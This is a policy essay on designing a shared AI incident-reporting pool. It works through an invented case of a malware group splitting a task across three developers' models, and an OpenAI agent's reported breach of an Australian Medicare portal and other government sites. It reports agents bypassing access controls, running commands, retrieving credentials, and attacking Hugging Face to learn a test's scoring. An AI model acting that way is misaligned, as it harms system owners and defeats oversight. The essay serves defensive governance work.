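A pool's success rate depends on which matches are counted. Suppose the pool sends 200 matches. Recipients review 100, confirm 60 and find that they had already caught 20 of those. The operator could truthfully report that 60 per cent of reviewed matches were correct. But only 30 per cent of all matches led to a confirmed case, and only 20 per cent led to a case the recipient had not already caught. Unreviewed matches should also stay in the time figures as open cases, because if they are left out, the pool will look faster as members ignore more matches.

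These measures show whether members act on the records, but not whether there is less misuse. To estimate that, an independent auditor could open test accounts that imitate known attackers and count how many the members find. Suppose that in the first year the members find 60 of 100 test accounts and 300 real attackers. If real attackers are as easy to find as the test accounts, there were about 500 of them. In the second year, the members find 80 of 100 test accounts and 320 real attackers, which suggests a total of about 400. Detected misuse rose even though actual misuse on the members' systems fell by a fifth. The estimate depends on how closely the test accounts imitate real attackers, and it leaves out anyone who has moved to a private model.

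The operator could look for those attackers by asking security firms and police what share of the AI-assisted attacks they investigate involved downloadable models. Investigators won't always know, but if the share rises sharply while the members' own cases fall, much of the apparent success is probably displacement.

The pool could also measure its own effect by holding back a random half of its matches for a week. It should do this only for minor misuse, such as spam, and never where a delay could put someone in danger. If developers close 30 per cent of the accounts whose matches they receive that week, and 10 per cent of those whose matches are held back, then sharing the matches raised the closure rate by about 20 percentage points. Insurers can hardly run such a test on the whole of ClaimSearch now that their daily work depends on it, so an AI pool should plan one before its members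 rely on the service.

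## A shared AI reporting system tested on two cases

A pool that plans its own tests from the start also needs settled rules for its records. This section combines the design choices drawn from the insurance systems into one specification, then tests how well they work together on an invented case of misuse and a real failure, OpenAI's breach of an Australian Medicare portal.

### The specification

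| | Event log entry | Misuse report | Failure report | Published lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | Dates, type of event, model and version, who ran it, whose systems it affected, whether the safeguard held | Link to the event, an identifier or technique, grounds for suspicion | Link to the event, the control that failed, how the developer found out | What went wrong, which systems may share the weakness, how to test for it |
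| Who may see it | The operator's analysts; members see combined figures | Members see "hit" or "no hit", and their security teams can then ask for the grounds | Analysts first, then members' safety and security staff | Anyone |
| Permitted uses | Linking reports and calculating rates | Looking for attacks in one's own logs; never the sole reason to refuse a customer | Testing and repairing safeguards; never penalties or product planning | Any, and the advice is voluntary |
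| Standard of proof | System logs show the event | The filer saw the misuse itself and has more than a reasonable suspicion of the person it lists | Logs show what happened; the filer may mark a cause as "suspected" | Analysts have checked the evidence, or a second developer has reproduced the failure |
| Retention | As long as the database runs, without personal data | One year, renewable after new activity; a few weeks for IP addresses; immediate deletion if the filer clears the person | Two years after the repair | Permanent, with corrections |

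Each developer keeps its own list of attackers' identifiers. Software compares the lists in scrambled form, so no central copy exists. A developer may check only identifiers from its open cases.

The deadlines for reporting a failure run from when a developer first has good evidence that its system entered someone else's, even if it can't yet explain how. The developer then has 72 hours to tell the affected organisation and four business days to send the operator a first report. These deadlines are adapted from SAFE's draft.

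A notice to an affected organisation counts only after somebody there has acknowledged it. The operator keeps a directory of security contacts, but the directory can't list every organisation that an agent might break into. The national cybersecurity agency therefore receives a copy of the notice and serves as the contact for organisations not listed.

### Who should run it

| Operator | Trust | Access for newcomers | Independence | Funding |
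|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association | Members know it; outsiders may doubt it | Depends on competitors unless binding rules apply | Weak, because members control it | Steady fees from the companies it must check |
| Independent non-profit | Acceptable to most sides, but it has to earn a reputation | Can set open criteria | Strong if no member controls the board or the budget | Hardest to secure |
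| Commercial company | Good with data, but members may fear other uses of it | Wants customers, though its prices may exclude small ones | Not tied to one member, but dependent on large clients | Pays for itself |
| Public agency | Victims may trust it more than developers do | Can admit anyone the law allows | Independent of developers, not of the government | Taxes, which a new government can cut |

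A trade association could start a shared reporting system soonest, because the Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange records under a signed agreement. But Insurance Ireland opened its database to companies outside its membership only after the European Commission investigated it, and an AI association would also be tempted to favour its members.

Developers have a recent reason to be wary of reporting to a public agency. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models offline (Hersman, 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment*). Anthropic disputed the decision and described the trigger as a narrow jailbreak. It restored access at the end of the month, after reaching an agreement with the government. A developer may therefore hesitate to report a new jailbreak to officials who could respond by shutting down its product.

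Hersman nevertheless wants a centre where government and industry share information about AI threats. The government has classified information about hostile groups that companies can't get themselves. This is a good reason for an agency to supply warnings to the pool, but it can do that without running the pool. The best precedent for a public operator is NASA, which collects aviation reports but leaves penalties to another agency.

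A commercial company is well suited to handling misuse reports, because most of the work is matching reports, and a company that is paid for useful matches has a reason to keep improving its software. The company should work under contract to a non-profit board that decides who may join, what members pay and what else the company may do with the data. American insurers divided the work in a similar way when ISO took over the claims records and NICB kept the investigations.

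An independent non-profit with its own analysts is better placed to handle failure reports, because a commercial operator might soften findings about its largest client and a trade association might do so for any member. The analysts should also ask members for evidence of their repairs, since "trust is not a security control", a line the Linux Foundation quotes from SAFE's draft.

A non-profit's weak point is its funding. A levy on all large developers, like the one that funds Britain's IFB, would help, and no company should pay more than a quarter of the budget. The non-profit could then survive if an offended member left. It would also hold the event log, and the matching company would see only the incident numbers it needs to link its cases.

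### A malware group at three developers

This case is invented. A group wants a program that steals saved passwords, and it divides the work so that no single developer sees the whole plan. It asks developer A's model to design the program, and the model refuses. The group uses an API key stolen from a company that makes software for dentists to get developer B's model to write code that copies browser files. It uses its own account at developer C to get help sending small files to a web domain.

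Automatic monitoring at B and C has flagged this activity, and both have opened cases. But copying files and sending them somewhere are ordinary programming tasks. C has also opened a case on a student who keeps asking how password stealers work.

1. **Monday:** A closes the group's account and files an event log entry and a misuse report. It adds the group's email address, telephone number and web domain to its list.
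2. **Monday night:** The software finds three matches. The web domain appears in B's case and in C's case on the group. The telephone number appears in C's case on the student. C temporarily blocks both of its accounts from using hacking tools.
3. **Tuesday:** B and C ask A for its grounds. A's security team sends the dates and the two prompts that reveal what the group wanted.
4. **Wednesday morning:** B recognises its part of the program, cancels the stolen key and warns the dental software company. C closes the group's account. Each files its own misuse report, because each has found the misuse in its own logs. B's report lists the suspected user and not the owner of the key.
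5. **Wednesday afternoon:** C discovers that the student's telephone number came from a service that rents the same numbers to one customer after another. The payment card is different, and the student's questions concern a published malware sample for a course. C restores the account, tells the student that a shared record played a part, and marks the match as wrong. A removes the number from its list.

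Without the pool, A would have closed one account and the group would have finished its program with the other two. If developers closed accounts automatically after a match, the student would have lost access to C. If C had then filed a report based only on the match, the student could have lost access to the other two models as well.

The models at B and C complied, so both developers also file failure reports. The analysts can compare the three cases and see that the group split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. A few weeks later they publish a lesson with tests that any developer can run. A's report alone would not have led to this lesson, because A's model had refused.

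The design found the group at B and C only because both had already opened cases. If C had noticed nothing, there would have been no identifier from C to compare. Checking A's list against every account at C would avoid this problem, but it would produce far more wrong matches like the student's.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company's statement, reproduced at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figures. It discovered a way into the computers behind the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency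 Services Australia, and ran commands there. OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records.

Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, tabled in the Australian parliament in November, provide a fairly exact timeline. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the break-in at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in the United States). ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, which appears to be a mistake.

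OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of earlier agent runs. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message the following afternoon. They started testing the reported flaw on Monday, 14 September, and confirmed it a day later.

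The news then moved slowly through the government. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

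OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it, and the government took nine more to inform the prime minister's office. Most public criticism concerned OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach, but noticing it may have taken nearly twice as long.

### The same breach under the specification

Suppose OpenAI had belonged to the pool and kept to its deadlines, with the clock starting on 12 August.

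| Who learns | What they learn | Actual date | Under the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team | Its agent broke into the portal | By 12 August | The same |
| Services Australia | Where the flaw is and how the agent used it | 11 September | By 15 August |
| Australian Signals Directorate | An AI agent entered a government system | 15 September | By 15 August |
| The pool's analysts | Which control failed at OpenAI, as far as it knows | No such body | By 18 August |
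| Prime minister's office | The breach and the agency affected | 19 September | 24 August, if officials again took nine days |
| Other developers | What to look for in their own logs | 24 September, from the news | Late August |

Services Australia would have had about four more weeks to fix the flaw. The agent had no known malicious purpose, but anyone else could have found the same flaw during that time. Requiring an acknowledgement would also have kept the notice from sitting unread in an inbox.

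Nothing in the specification would have shortened the first 54 days. The agent's failed attempt earlier that morning to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, should have been a warning. An attempt to get around an access control belongs in the event log, but OpenAI could log it only if its monitoring detected it. Members must tell the operator what share of their agent runs they monitor, so an auditor might have asked about the gap, but probably not that morning.

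OpenAI says it waited to finish its investigation so that it could give the agencies a detailed account. A first report with fields marked "unknown" removes that reason for delay, but it will also contain more mistakes. Even the September email, sent a month after the discovery, said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, while the later statement listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. Under the specification, everyone who received the first version would automatically get the correction, and Services Australia would know to change its passwords.

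OpenAI's September statement describes what its agents did at four Australian bodies. The cases differ widely, which makes them a good test of the event log:

- At Services Australia, an agent ran commands and retrieved internal files.
- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information was meant to be accessible.
- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a public mapping tool returned technical settings and logs as well as statistics.
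- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to bypass access controls failed, and the data that agents downloaded seems to have been public.

The log would at first hold four entries under one incident number. The first is clearly a break-in and the last is a near miss. The two in between would have "unknown" in the field for whether a safeguard held. Reporting only the Medicare breach would have made the problem look like one badly protected website. OpenAI later reported a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), so the operator would have had to add entries as the company's review continued.

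A warning in late August would have given other developers a reason to check their own records sooner. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. The warning could have prompted the same review at every member, and the operator could have recorded the results, including those of reviews that found nothing.

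Australia might have learned from the pool in September that such break-ins were happening elsewhere, but not who the victims were. The pool would tell each government about its own systems and leave foreign victims unnamed in its published lessons. Albanese said he did not know of other cases when he announced the Medicare breach, according to The Queenslander's *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). AI agents had also entered the websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

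Earlier notice can also bring earlier publicity. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Publication of any lesson should therefore wait until the affected organisation has fixed the flaw, but not indefinitely, because other organisations may run the same software.

### When a match is wrong or a report is late

The student in the invented case lost some tools for two days. Every restriction ends automatically after three days unless an employee confirms it, so a forgotten case can't turn into a permanent ban. The rule doesn't help if the employee makes the same mistake as the software. A tired employee who sees a matching telephone number and a dozen questions about password stealers could easily confirm the restriction. The student would then have to appeal and explain that the number used to belong to someone else.

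Late filing is harder to detect. Auditors can compare the date of a report with the dates on a developer's internal tickets and alerts, and the operator can publish each member's typical delay as a broad range. A fee that rises with each day of delay is a better penalty than withholding safety lessons, provided it stays well below the cost of hiding the incident. But the fee depends on the date of discovery, which a company can dispute. If OpenAI could have counted the delay from the end of its investigation, its email of 10 September might have been on time.

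A developer that monitors very little may contribute less than one that reports late, because it will discover few failures, yet it can have a perfect record of reporting on time. Audits of monitoring make this less attractive, but auditors can't examine logs that nobody kept.

### If the pool itself leaks

The pool would attract thieves because it gathers the weaknesses of many companies in one place. Suppose members file 20 failure reports a month and take three months on average to repair each weakness. The operator then holds about 60 reports on unrepaired weaknesses. If members made repairs within a month, a thief would find only about 20.

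The thief could also be an AI agent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test was scored, and descriptions of failed controls might be just as useful to an agent looking for a way around a control. The operator should therefore keep failure reports on systems that no member's agents can reach, not even the agents that members use to read the lessons.

Three other precautions limit the damage:

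- Developers keep the exact commands and jailbreak texts on their own systems until the repair. The operator's copy describes which control failed and whom to ask.
- Separate organisations hold the failure reports and run the matching software, so a single break-in does not expose both. The lists of suspected attackers stay with the developers.
- The operator adds a few invented records and words them slightly differently for each member. If one turns up outside the pool, the wording shows whose copy leaked.

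These precautions make a theft less valuable but not harmless. A skilled attacker can learn from a summary where to look, and an employee can repeat its contents without copying anything. A leaked misuse list from even one developer would warn real attackers and expose people who had done nothing wrong. The legal protection for failure reports would also help less, since customers and journalists could read the stolen analysis even if a court excluded it as evidence. Members will consider that risk when deciding how frankly to write.

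### A developer outside the pool

The replay assumed that OpenAI was a member. If OpenAI had stayed outside a working pool in August 2026, as it stayed outside the alliance behind SAFE, the analysts would have received nothing and Services Australia would have had no promised deadline.

The operator can accept reports from victims and independent researchers, and it can send urgent warnings to developers that have not joined. It should also let people file anonymously, which only three of the 12 reporting schemes that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allowed. An engineer at a company outside the pool may have no other safe way to report a failure. None of these channels would have revealed the Medicare breach unless such an engineer had reported it, because the victim had noticed nothing. Australia's deputy opposition leader, Jane Hume, said the government detected the breach only because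 OpenAI reported it.

Only a law can impose a deadline on a developer that refuses to join. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the official inquiry into the breach, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for agents that misbehave without causing a cyber incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty yet and set no starting date.

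An Australian law could cover OpenAI because the company does business in the country. It would be much harder to enforce against a developer with no staff or customers there, and it would hardly affect someone who runs a downloaded model at home. When an agent that the law can't easily reach breaks into a system, the victim may be the only one able to report it, and can do so only after noticing the break-in.
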